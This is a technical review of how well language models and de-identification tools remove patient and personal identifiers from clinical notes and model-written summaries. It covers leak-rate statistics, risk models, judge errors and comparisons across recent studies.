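A model that leaks in 3% of its summaries would show no leaks in a sample of 100 summaries about one time in 20. More generally, zero leaks in *n* summaries rules out leak rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

To claim a leak rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a hospital needs to check 2,995 summaries and find no leaks, because 2,995 is the smallest *n* for which 0.999^*n* is no more than 0.05. For 99% confidence, it needs 4,603 summaries without a leak. If it finds one leak, it needs about 4,740 summaries in total to support the claim at 95% confidence.

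Small samples easily miss rare leaks. A random sample of 100 of the Yellow Card reports would have had a 77% chance of revealing no leaks, mainly because most such samples would contain only one or two reports with a name.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that testers often break. The sample has to be a random selection of the documents the model will handle in use. The summaries have to be independent, so 100 summaries of 20 patients' notes count as fewer than 100 independent summaries. The checker has to detect every leak. If it detects only 80% of them, finding no leaks in 100 summaries is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%.

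### From leaks to identified patients

A leak does not always identify somebody. Scaiano and colleagues try to calculate how often it does. They assume that one leaked direct identifier, or two leaked quasi-identifiers, is enough to identify a patient.

For direct identifiers, the chance that a record leaks at least one is

1 − (1 − *w*₁(1 − *r*₁)) × (1 − *w*₂(1 − *r*₂)) × ...

where *w* is the share of records that contain a given kind of identifier and *r* is its all-or-nothing recall. Suppose that every record contains names, with an all-or-nothing recall of 97%, and that 90% contain a record number, with 99%. The chance of a leak is 1 − 0.97 × 0.991, or 3.9%.

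If the software has replaced the other identifiers with surrogates, a reader also has to recognise the leaked one as real. Scaiano and colleagues put the chance of that at 10% when all-or-nothing recall is at least 90%, which lowers the risk to about 0.39%. If the data is not public, they also multiply by the chance that a recipient will try to identify anyone, which they estimate from the recipient's security, contract and motives. If that chance is 10%, the final risk is about 0.04%.

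The calculation for quasi-identifiers accounts for repetition because an item that appears several times has several chances to leak. If a record mentions six quasi-identifiers twice each, a system with 97% recall would leak two or more of them about 4.5% of the time, before accounting for surrogates.

Ford and colleagues adapt the model to research databases that outsiders cannot enter or copy from. Their version is simpler:

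risk = chance of a leak × chance that an attacker recognises it × chance that the attacker gets access

They estimate the first at 0.01 to 0.03, based on the recall of the best systems, and the other two at close to zero, so the product is tiny. This is a sensible argument for letting vetted researchers use de-identified notes in a locked database, but each part of it is weaker for a summary that somebody intends to send out.

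The first term is a miss rate per identifier. At 97% recall, 3% of identifiers leak, but by the *r*^*n* formula 49% of records with 22 identifiers leak at least one. Most of those leaks would be dates or other details that don't identify anyone by themselves, so the risk to patients is lower than 49% but may be higher than 3%.

The second term relies on the early, optimistic studies of surrogates. Replacing 0.1 with 0.268, the rate from the later test, raises the risk in the example above from 0.39% to about 1%. A summary without surrogates gets no reduction from this term.

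The third term disappears when the hospital publishes the summary or emails it to the person it is hiding something from. The terms are also connected. A nurse at Keller's practice is more likely than a stranger to see the summary and to recognise her, so multiplying the averages for all readers would understate the risk.

The most serious problem with Scaiano and colleagues' model is that it does not count unlisted details, such as being the only vet on an island. They assume that once the software has removed or replaced an identifier, nobody can use it to identify the patient, though they relax this where the software only makes a detail more general. A summary with no listed identifiers would have a leak term of zero, and therefore a total risk of zero, even if every neighbour recognised Keller. Ford and colleagues discuss unlisted details, but say that nobody can quantify the risk from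 them in free text because each document contains different ones.

Some assumptions err in the other direction. A leaked "James" will rarely identify anyone, yet Scaiano and colleagues count it as a full identification.

Their treatment of uncertainty is worth copying even if one disagrees with their model. Ages appeared in only two of the 120 documents they tested, so the measured recall for ages was close to meaningless. They therefore calculate a confidence interval for the risk and require its upper end to be below the limit. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* applies the same rule to a drug trial report, using the limit of 0.09 that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend.

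Another approach is to attack the text and see who can be identified. *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents* (2024) proposes a machine-learning attack as an alternative to estimating risk from recall. *A False Sense of Privacy* uses attacks to look for sensitive facts that a reader could deduce from apparently harmless details. A successful attack proves that there is a risk, but an attack may fail only because it is weak.

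### Errors of automatic judges

Reading 2,995 summaries by hand is tedious, so researchers usually have a language model judge whether each one leaks. Even a good judge can distort the results when leaks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 summaries leak, and the judge catches eight of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will flag about 18 summaries, more than half of them wrongly. The reported leak rate will then be about 1.8% instead of 1%.

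People can correct the false alarms by reading the flagged summaries, but they will not find the two missed leaks that way, because those are among the 982 summaries the judge passed.

Kim and colleagues had people review all 140 proximity leaks that their judge found in one model's output, and the reviewers confirmed 98% of them. Two different judges also agreed on 97% of about 5,000 cases. These are good results, but the review could reveal only false alarms, not leaks the judge missed, and two judges can agree because they both miss the same leaks.

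Such a shared blind spot appeared when Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o and Microsoft's detection program Presidio to find leaks. Both missed pronouns that revealed the patient's sex, though human annotators had marked them. A larger sample would not fix this, because the judge would make the same mistake every time. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example over whether the illnesses of a patient's parents counted as a leak.

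A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a photograph in which they had obscured Leonardo DiCaprio and another man. When they asked whether anything in the picture could identify DiCaprio, the model answered yes. When they asked whether he could be identified "conclusively", it answered no, but cited several of the same clues as before. When they asked who the two people were, without mentioning DiCaprio, it named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson.

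A judge that already knows the protected fact can see a leak in details that would not have led an uninformed reader to it. A judge that doesn't know the fact can try to guess it from the summary, but one failed guess is weak evidence of privacy, because the guesses changed when researchers repeated the question. Testers can learn more about what a judge misses by planting leaks on purpose and counting how many it finds. In a canary test, researchers put an invented fact into the source and search the output for it, which requires no judge if the model repeats the fact word for word.

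### Contrastive privacy

Bissias and colleagues propose a test that relies on embeddings and needs neither a list of identifying details nor a judge's verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and the distance between two embeddings shows how different the texts are in meaning.

Suppose a company wants to release a set of emails without revealing that they concern a certain person. The tester takes a reference email that names the person and runs it through the redaction tool, which gives a version before redaction and a version after. The tester then compares both versions with another redacted email from the set:

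violation = distance to the redacted reference − distance to the original reference

The violation is the email's distance in meaning from the redacted reference minus its distance from the original, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, if those distances are 0.42 and 0.30, the violation is 0.12. The email is then closer in meaning to the original, which names the person, so it may still contain something that points to them.

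The tester repeats this for every pair of emails and reports the largest violation, called the resolution. Zero is the best score. The test also shows which pair produced the largest violation, so somebody can read those emails and look for the cause.

Bissias and colleagues tried this on 1,841 emails from the energy company Enron that mentioned its chairman, Ken Lay. They redacted the emails with four widely available tools, each on its most inclusive standard setting.

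| Tool | Emails that still contained "Ken Lay" | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 225 (12.2%) | 0.30 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 9 (0.5%) | 0.20 |
| Microsoft Presidio | 17 (0.9%) | 0.19 |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0 | 0.14 |

The contrastive test led to an email saying that its addressee had sold $101 million of Enron stock while urging employees to buy it, which identifies Lay to anyone who followed the scandal. A search for Lay's name would have given Google's tool a perfect score.

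The resolution depends on the single worst pair, so it does not measure how common leaks are. Amazon's tool, for example, left the name in fewer emails than Microsoft's but had a slightly worse resolution. The number is also hard to interpret by itself, so for comparison the researchers measured how strongly the same family of embedding models connects descriptions of everyday things. A violation of 0.14 would be negligible only to a reader who saw no connection between an orange and a lemon in more than 99% of comparisons.

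The researchers prove that a perfect score guarantees privacy under certain conditions, mainly that the embedding model connects every identifying detail with what the tool removed. In practice nobody can be sure of this, and a perfect score can be wrong. One set of photographs had a perfect score, a resolution of zero, even though the words "Leonardo DiCaprio" were clearly legible behind the blacked-out faces. The researchers had chosen what to black out by trying to improve the score from that same embedding model, which had not detected the text.

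Three embedding models each scored 94 redacted sets of photographs and gave perfect scores to 4, 11 and 2 of them, respectively. No set got a perfect score from all three.

Leakage is harder to measure for ordinary people than for celebrities because the embedding model hasn't been trained on pictures of them. Bissias and colleagues generated pictures of an imaginary child and hid the head and skin. The standard model gave a resolution of zero. After they trained it on pictures of the child, it gave 0.15 for the same redacted pictures, and the score returned to zero only when they hid the clothes too. A test of Keller's summary would presumably need a model with some information about her island.

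### Guessing a hidden attribute

A more common test asks a language model to guess one fact about a person, such as their sex or occupation, and treats a wrong guess as a sign of privacy. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, show how this can go wrong. They compare the probability that the model gives to the true answer before reading the text (*π*) with the probability it gives afterwards (*p*):

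leakage = (*p* − *π*) / (1 − *π*), or zero if this is negative

If a model gives Keller's correct sex a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.95 after reading "she", leakage is 0.9. Unlike the Privasis test, this score does not penalise a text for what the model would have guessed anyway.

The weakness is in how the score treats wrong answers. The researchers built an editor that swapped the sex of everyone it protected, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". On a set of medical exam questions, this led the guessing model to guess the wrong sex for 74% of the people it was asked about. Overall leakage was 0.54 with swapping and 0.66 when the same words were blacked out, so swapping appeared safer.

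But anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. When the researchers told the model about it, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. A random surrogate is safer here, since no rule turns "Helen Marsh" back into "Maria Keller". A summarizing model that mistakenly calls Keller "he" would also get credit for protecting her.

One remedy is to measure how well the guesses separate men from women, even if the labels are reversed, because guesses that are nearly always wrong reveal as much as guesses that are nearly always right. By that measure, the swapping editor fell from first place to sixth of eight.

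Duong and colleagues also changed the model that did the guessing, which altered 124 of 504 verdicts on which of two texts leaked less. Only five of these reversed. In the rest, the difference went from statistically clear to unclear, or from unclear to clear. A ranking based on one guessing model is therefore fairly likely to have the order right, but it can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

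The guessing model may also answer about the wrong person. In a set of court judgments, it was very good at identifying the sex of the first person named. For everyone else it tended to give the first person's sex, and so did worse than chance. The combined score for both groups was almost exactly what random guessing would produce, which made the protection look excellent. A combined score could hide a leak in the same way for a summary that mentions Keller, her doctor and her brother, so testers should score the first person named separately from the others.

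## How well do current models remove identifiers from full notes?

Removing identifiers from a full note is easier than writing a safe summary, because the model only has to copy the text and replace certain words. A model that fails to recognise an identifier in this task will probably leave it out of a summary only by luck. In a detailed test at Texas Children's Hospital, the best-balanced model removed 96% of the identifiers that people had marked. Both the model and the people missed many identifiers that only the hospital's own staff would recognise.

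### The Texas Children's study

Palacios and colleagues drew 100 notes at random from the hospital's cancer service. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in them, about 53 per note. Dates made up 72% of these and names 22%.

Eight language models then received each note with a prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories and asked for exactly the same text with each identifier replaced by a placeholder. The researchers also ran two programs built for de-identification. OpenMed PII is a small neural network trained to label identifiers. Stanford's TiDE combines a name detector, pattern matching and a list of each patient's real identifiers. The language models had no such list, so the researchers ran TiDE without it, which may understate how well it works in a hospital.

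| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 88% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| TiDE, without its list | 75.9% | 80% |
| Pattern matching alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, at 0.92. DeepSeek missed fewer identifiers than Sonnet (about 90 versus 211) but wrongly removed more passages (2,264 versus 679). No model left more than 65% of the notes free of leaks.

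TiDE did badly wherever it needed context. It found every medical record number, but only 48% of telephone numbers and 16% of "other unique identifiers", such as staff codes. A four-digit pager number matches no standard pattern, but the words around it usually show what it is. The four leading language models found about twice as many telephone numbers as TiDE.

The language models' lead was much smaller on other notes from the same hospital. A separate team had marked 409 identifiers in 49 neurology notes, nearly all ordinary names, dates and numbers. TiDE's recall on these notes was 97.6%, higher than any language model's, and giving TiDE its list did not raise it. Opus 4.8 still had a slightly better F1, 0.894 against 0.866. The 20-point gap in the main test therefore depends heavily on the local shorthand in the cancer notes.

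### Identifiers that only local staff recognise

Palacios and colleagues found that 61 of Sonnet's 211 misses (29%) were local identifiers. These were 38 abbreviations of institutions (such as "TCH"), 15 names of buildings or facilities, and eight department or clinic codes. Most of the models treated "TCH" as a medical abbreviation and left it in.

The researchers then added four categories to the prompt, each with examples: staff names next to their credentials, pager numbers, institutions and their abbreviations, and named buildings. With this longer prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61 (79%). Its overall recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, averaged over five runs, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also began to remove harmless details such as clock times, drug doses and laboratory values. A third prompt told it, with examples, to keep these details, which raised precision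 to 82.9% but lowered recall to 96.9%.

Palacios and colleagues conclude that the models lacked instructions, not ability. This is convincing for the local identifiers, since only the prompt changed. However, the researchers wrote the extra categories after reading Sonnet's mistakes on these same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller. MiniMax M2.5's recall also fell by 14 points with the longer prompt.

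Local identifiers account for less than a third of Sonnet's misses (61 of 211). If Sonnet had caught them all, its recall would have been 97.2%. The other 150 misses were ordinary identifiers. The leading models often missed the same ones, such as ambiguous partial dates.

Models can also miss identifiers written in British hospital shorthand. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a hospital group in Oxford. One of them, AnonCAT, at first found only 24% of telephone numbers because it did not recognise internal extensions and bleep (pager) numbers. After further training on 365 local records, it found 99%. But the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of what it had learned before.

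### Does a second pass help?

One way to catch missed identifiers is to have a model check the output. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 such setups. In some, Sonnet reread its own output to look for identifiers it had missed. In others, Sonnet removed as much as possible and Opus restored whatever was plainly not an identifier. In still others, several models voted on each removal.

None of the 14 methods had a better F1 than one pass with the third prompt. The three best methods, including the single pass, averaged between 0.906 and 0.908 on ten notes, too small a sample to show that they are equally good. A vote among three models had the highest recall, 98.6% against 98.1%, but it needed three times as many model calls and produced more false alarms. The researchers attribute these results to the second pass having no new information. For example, if the prompt does not mention that "TCH"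 is a hospital, reading the note twice will not help.

Asking a model to check its own findings can make de-identification worse. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, a toolkit built around Google's Gemma 4 26B, which can run on one graphics card inside a hospital. When Burkin asked Gemma to review the identifiers it had flagged, it rejected so many real ones that recall fell by about 25 points, while precision rose by only three.

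Adding a different kind of detector worked much better. On nursing notes that Burkin used for development, Gemma alone found 95.6% of the identifiers and a small network trained on clinical notes found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, because the network caught 19 of the 23 places that Gemma missed, but precision fell from 88% to 57%.

### What the annotators had missed

While comparing these arrangements, Palacios and colleagues noticed that the models had removed 414 passages from the 100 notes that nobody had marked. The scoring had counted each one as a false alarm. The researchers took the ten notes with the most disagreement and had an expert co-author judge 49 of the passages in context. All 49 were real PHI, and many were hospital abbreviations, building names or operating room codes.

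The 49 passages contained only 22 different terms. Marking those terms wherever they appeared in the ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall with the basic prompt then fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Those percentages correspond to about 1,488 and 1,489 identifiers removed, so Sonnet had removed almost none of the 227 added ones. When its prompt included the local categories, its recall was 98.0%.

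The general effect of an incomplete gold standard is

true recall = (1 − *g*) × measured recall + *g* × *s*

where *g* is the share of real identifiers that the annotators missed and *s* is the share of those that the system removes anyway. In the ten notes, *g* was 227 / 1,758, or 13%, and *s* was close to zero.

Many older recall scores are therefore probably too high, and precision scores are probably too low. Software that learns from annotators' marks is likely to learn their omissions too, which keeps *s* low. Even if annotators missed 1% of identifiers, a system that missed the same ones and had a measured recall of 99% would have a true miss rate of about 2%, twice the published rate.

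Errors in a gold standard can also put systems in the wrong order. Sonnet had its best F1 with the basic prompt on the original marks, but on the corrected marks that prompt did worse than the two that named local identifiers.

There is little reason to think that 13% is typical, though. The researchers chose the ten notes because the disagreement was greatest there, and nobody has reviewed the other 365 passages. The annotators had also settled questions together, whereas the organisers of the 2014 contest had each note marked twice independently. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) also mentions models that flagged plausible identifiers missing from the gold standard. But in *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues checked 2,000 disagreements in MIMIC-III, a large public collection of American hospital records, and found that the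 existing labels had missed only four identifiers, all single initials, and had wrongly marked 90 ordinary words.

It is also debatable whether "TCH" has to be removed. Palacios and colleagues call its removal a legal requirement. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, a study of Greek discharge notes, interpret Safe Harbor as not requiring the removal of a hospital's name. On that reading, some of the 227 added identifiers would not count as leaks. A researcher who obtained the notes from Texas Children's learns nothing from "TCH", but the name of a clinic building could show which patients had a particular illness.

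### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from Stanford cover a wider range of notes. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,381 notes chosen to represent many kinds of patient and document, with 10,229 marked identifiers. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), the successor to TiDE, tests a small network on those notes and on the notes from the 2014 contest, which came from another institution.

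| Source | System | Notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posada and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | SHIELD | 90%* | 91%* |
| Posada and colleagues | TIDE 2.0 | SHIELD | 88% | 88% |
| Posada and colleagues | TIDE 2.0 | 2014 contest | 77% | 87% |
| Burkin | DeidSharp, set for recall | Nursing notes | 98.9% | 54% |
| Burkin | DeidSharp, set for precision | Nursing notes | 96.5% | 83% |
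| Burkin | DeidSharp, set for recall | Discharge summaries | 95.3% | 96% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Microsoft Azure | Oxford records | 95.0% | 93% |
| Kuo and colleagues | GPT-4, early 2024 version | Oxford records | 92.4% | 87% |
| Rorris and colleagues | Morpheus | Greek, synthetic | 96.6% | not given |

*Average over nine kinds of identifier, each counted equally.

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers counted in different ways. TIDE 2.0 gets credit for an identifier only if it covers at least 80% of the identifier and assigns the right category. Lowering that threshold to 50% raises its recall on the contest notes from 77% to 82%. Counting characters and ignoring categories raises it to 95%. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the system covers any part of it.

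Even under one rule, results can vary widely between sets of notes. TIDE 2.0 found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes but only 39% in the contest notes, and its recall for telephone numbers fell from 85% to 56%. The researchers suspect that local names and formats explain the drop, but they did not examine the misses. Even large models miss many places. None of the four language models tested on SHIELD found more than 66% of them.

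Earlier studies are even harder to compare. Aghakasiri and colleagues list three that ran GPT-4 on the 2014 contest notes without giving it examples. Two reported 99% accuracy and the third reported 41%. Accuracy is also a poor measure, since most words in a note are not identifiers. In Aghakasiri and colleagues' own test on MIMIC-III, a version of Microsoft's Presidio was 98% accurate but missed a quarter of the identifying words.

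The Greek study shows why the kind of identifier a system misses matters. Morpheus, which uses rules and small neural networks, left at least one identifier in 42% of the notes, but 73% of what it left concerned the hospital, mostly its letterhead. Only 10% of the notes kept anything linked to the patient, usually a fragment such as a month and year, and none kept the patient's full name, telephone number or date of birth. Gemini wrote the notes to fixed layouts, so identifiers may be harder to remove from real notes.

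On the Oxford records, people still do slightly better than models. Two clinicians marked the same records, and Kuo and colleagues found a recall of 98.6% when they scored one against the other. Every disagreement arose because one of the clinicians had overlooked a word.

### Small models inside the hospital

Hospitals often cannot send notes to an outside company, so they need a system that runs on their own computers. Price is less of an obstacle, since Sonnet cost under one cent per note in the Texas study.

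Small models can remove identifiers well if they have been trained on similar notes. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of BERT, a compact language model from 2018, on 1,000 discharge summaries. All three reached 99% recall and 99% precision while processing roughly 1,500 to 2,400 words per second. Llama 3.3 70B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, reached 97% recall and 75% precision at 10 words per second.

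The 99% probably overstates the model's performance, because the same program had invented the identifiers in both the training and test notes. When the researchers switched to Spanish or Bengali names, addresses and numbers, the basic BERT model's recall fell to 77% and 75%, while Llama 70B stayed at 95% or above. A hospital using the BERT model would have protected some patients much less well than others. Training on identifiers from several cultures largely prevented this drop in recall, even for a culture the model had not seen.

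A large model can also label training notes in place of human annotators. Posada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 13,000 notes, then trained a network of 184 million parameters on the labels. The smaller network's average recall on SHIELD was 81%, compared with 90% for Gemini, and it did worse than Gemini on every kind of identifier.

DeidSharp requires no training, and Gemma took 0.4 seconds per nursing note. But on those notes it was not significantly better than deid, a rule-based program from 2008, which found 97.3% of the identifiers. Deid's developers had used the same notes to build it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is also small enough to run locally, found 33%. For Dutch notes, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a compact model was much faster than the language model tested, which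 also handled the layout of real notes poorly.

### What over-redaction costs

The easiest way to get high recall is to remove too much. In the Oxford test, Llama 3 8B had 99.0% recall but only 7.7% precision, so it made about 12 wrong removals for every right one, including diagnoses and symptoms. Gemma 7B, another small model of that generation, invented medical histories and treatment advice.

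Deleting a "the" lowers precision as much as deleting a diagnosis, so Aghakasiri and colleagues had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 false alarms from each of several systems. On referral letters to arthritis specialists, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's 500 false alarms changed a clinical fact, compared with 14 of 500 for a combination of Presidio and a clinical version of BERT.

Llama looks worse by that measure, but it made far fewer false alarms in total, 2,404 against the combination's 29,609. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 430 harmful deletions for Llama and 830 for the combination, or about two and four per letter. On discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, half of Llama's false alarms changed a clinical fact, or about 13 per summary. Physicians rated more than three-quarters of those they reviewed as serious.

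Better instructions can prevent much of this. In the Texas study, the prompt that listed what to leave alone raised the precision of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B from 20% to 92%, although that model had behaved erratically with the basic prompt.

Rorris and colleagues marked 6,747 clinical details that should have stayed unchanged, and Morpheus altered 2.8% of them. Three-quarters of the altered details were drug names or eponyms, which are medical terms that contain a person's name. Because Morpheus replaces what it removes with surrogates, it could change the names in Maria Keller's "Erdheim-Chester disease" to invented ones. Blacking out the names would at least show the next doctor that something was missing.

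## How often do model-written summaries leak identifiers?

Hughes and colleagues told language models to keep names, dates, places, ages and sex out of their summaries. Between a fifth and nearly all of the summaries still contained at least one of these details, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of document. Few of these leaks seem to have been names. In a smaller comparison with doctors, the models leaked names at most 2% of the time and sex up to 26%.

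### Putting identities back into anonymous records

Hospitals and courts remove identifiers from records before releasing them, so Hughes and colleagues had to add invented ones. They used hospital records from Discharge Me!, a collection derived from the MIMIC database, and refugee cases from the AsyLex collection. For each document, a program generated a fictional person with a name, age, sex, race, date and place of birth, and home address. GPT-4o then wrote these details into the gaps, so "Mr. ___ is a ___ yr old patient" became "Mr. Sanchez is a 50-year-old patient".

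The hospital records average 1,778 words and about 61 personal details each, and the court cases 2,372 words and 13 details. The test sets held 743 records and 303 cases. Six models summarized them, using six methods:

- **Plain summary.** The prompt asks for a summary and does not mention privacy.
- **Private summary.** The prompt adds a list of what not to reveal: all ages, dates (including seasons and holidays), places, names of the patient or appellant and their families, and any sign of sex, including pronouns.
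- **Private summary with examples.** The model also sees a few summaries that contain no personal details.
- **Anonymize, then summarize.** The model removes the listed details from the whole document, then summarizes the result.
- **Summarize, then anonymize.** The model writes a summary of the original, then removes the listed details from it.
- **Step by step.** The model first answers questions about the document, such as whether it mentions anyone's race or any specific names. It then writes a private summary with its answers in front of it.

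GPT-4o inserted the identities, wrote some of the summaries and checked all of them for leaks, so it could have missed the same kinds of detail at every stage.

The researchers also set a maximum length of 1,024 tokens for every model, which may have affected the results more. If that limit covered the document as well as the summary, the models saw only the first part of most records.

### What a privacy instruction changes

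With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-Chat repeated 13.4% of the private tokens in the hospital records, and GPT-4o repeated 19.9%. The private prompt reduced these rates to 1.9% and 3.0%, respectively.

The instruction had almost no effect on the smallest Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. The model repeated 17.7% of the private tokens without the instruction and 17.6% with it. On court cases, the share rose from 19.7% to 21.7% with the instruction.

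These are the percentages of hospital summaries in which GPT-4o found at least one leak:

| Model | Plain | Private | Private, with examples | Anonymize first | Anonymize afterwards | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | >99 | 47 | 62 | 88 | 72 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | >99 | 71 | 74 | 84 | 75 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 90 | 90 | 71 | 84 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 89 | 98 | 95 | 87 | 99 |
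| Qwen2.5 14B | >99 | 94 | 87 | 86 | 99 | 81 |

And these are the percentages for court cases:

| Model | Plain | Private | Private, with examples | Anonymize first | Anonymize afterwards | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 86 | 66 | 46 | 43 | 21 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 86 | 82 | 70 | 67 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 71 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 88 | 88 | 74 | 74 | 87 |
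| Qwen2.5 14B | 89 | 88 | 86 | 89 | 79 | 83 |

The sixth model was Qwen2.5 7B. Three of its leak rates for hospital records match its rates for court cases to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

The court figures also seem to cover only part of the test set, since GPT-4o's figures are all fractions of 152, about half of the 303 documents in the set. With a sample of that size, a difference of four or five points between two methods means very little.

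### Summarize first or anonymize first?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is better to anonymize after summarizing, and their figures for court cases support this. Every model leaked in fewer summaries with this method than with the private prompt, and DeepSeek's leak rate fell from 66% to 21%. Anonymizing before summarizing worked about as well for the two Llama models and worse for the other three.

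On hospital records, the advice doesn't hold for the two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. DeepSeek leaked in 47% of its summaries with the private prompt and in 72% when it summarized and then anonymized. GPT-4o also did slightly better with the private prompt. For both models, anonymizing first was the worst method except for giving no privacy instruction.

Anonymizing first probably did so badly for two reasons. One is that the prompt for the second step was only "Summarize the following document". If the model had missed a detail in the first step, nothing in that prompt discouraged it from including the detail in the summary.

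The other reason is that records often repeat a name. If a record mentions the patient's name ten times and the model catches 97% of mentions, the *r*^*n* formula gives a 26% chance that it misses at least one, and a single missed mention can put the name in the summary. If the model summarizes first and the summary contains the name once, the chance is 3%. The gap would be smaller if misses tended to occur together in the same records.

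None of the six methods combined the private prompt with an anonymizing pass afterwards, although nothing prevents a hospital from doing both.

A different experiment gives some reason to anonymize documents before a model sees them. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, studied a system in which GPT-4o-mini answers requests using a stored collection of documents. They used 300 news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They anonymized either the documents beforehand or the model's answers afterwards. GPT-4o-mini, given a second prompt, scored leakage from 0 (none) to 100.

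| What happens to each identifier | News, before / after | Emails, before / after | Court cases, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 8 / 23 | 31 / 38 | 40 / 57 |
| Replaced with a label such as "PERSON" | 36 / 29 | 48 / 43 | 59 / 67 |
| Replaced with a surrogate | 14 / 11 | 30 / 18 | 34 / 26 |

Deleting identifiers protected more when it was done before summarizing, while replacing them with surrogates worked better afterward. The researchers also tested methods that add random noise to the wording, at several strengths. Anonymizing first gave the lower leakage score in 24 of the 36 combinations of method and collection.

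For these privacy scores, Bodea and colleagues asked the model to list all the private information it could find in a document, not to summarize it. When they anonymized afterwards, they anonymized that list. This may be harder than anonymizing a summary, because a name in a list has no sentence around it to help the software recognise it.

The model did write summaries as a test of usefulness, and anonymizing afterwards looked far better there. Summaries of news articles scored 0.93 for word overlap with the original summary when identifiers were deleted afterwards, against 0.47 when they were deleted from the articles first. Much of this gap follows from the design. Anonymizing afterwards only removes a few words from the original summary, while anonymizing first means writing a new one, which will use different words even if it is just as good. Both orders scored 0.80 on a measure of similarity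 in meaning.

It therefore remains unsettled which order is better. If the text is anonymized first, the model writing the summary never has to receive the full original, an advantage that neither study measured. A hospital could remove identifiers on its own computers and send only the result to an outside company.

### Examples and reasoning

When models were shown examples of private summaries, the leak rate on hospital records rose for four of the five models in Hughes and colleagues' table, with DeepSeek's going from 47% to 62%. On court cases, the rate fell for four of the five, and DeepSeek's went from 66% to 46%. Hughes and colleagues report that the examples increase leakage, which matches the hospital results but not the court results.

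Some of the confusion comes from measuring leakage in two ways. When given examples, DeepSeek leaked in fewer court case summaries, but its share of leaked tokens rose slightly, from 1.79% to 1.91%, so it exposed fewer people but revealed a little more about them.

Working step by step also had mixed effects. On hospital records, it raised DeepSeek's leak rate from 47% to 84% and GPT-4o's from 71% to 83%, but it was the best method for Llama 70B, cutting its rate from 90% to 57%. The increases may be due to the prompt's design. When asked which names and places a record contains, a model may well write them down, and those answers then appear directly above the instruction to summarize. For Llama 70B, the reminder of what counts as private may have helped more than the list of identifiers hurt.

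No prompt was best for every model, so a hospital can't safely copy a method from a study of a different model. It has to test its chosen model on its own kind of document.

### Fine-tuning helped on court cases

Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Each training example paired a document containing an invented identity with an anonymous summary. They trained separate models on 3,436 hospital records and on 1,184 court cases.

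On court cases, the private prompt cut Llama 70B's leak rate from 71% to 0.65%, Llama 8B's from 88% to 0.66%, and Qwen 14B's from 88% to 2%.

Much of this may be because the summaries are short. The anonymous court summaries in the training data average 20 words. A model that learns to write 20 words about a case of 2,372 words has little room to leak anything or to include the facts of the case. The study did not measure how many of those facts the summaries kept.

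The text describes dramatic reductions in leaks after fine-tuning, particularly in medicine, but the results table shows no such reduction for hospital records. With the private prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 8B leaked in 99% of its hospital summaries, up from 89% before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned Qwen 14B leaked in 93%, about the same as before. The table gives no figures for the fine-tuned Llama 70B on hospital records.

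The exception is the step-by-step prompt, with which both models apparently leaked in only 11% of hospital summaries. But with the same prompt they apparently leaked in 96–97% of court summaries, compared with 13% or less for every other method. Most likely, somebody swapped the step-by-step rows between the two tables. If so, with every prompt, fine-tuning worked well for court cases, but the small fine-tuned models leaked in nearly 90% or more of hospital summaries.

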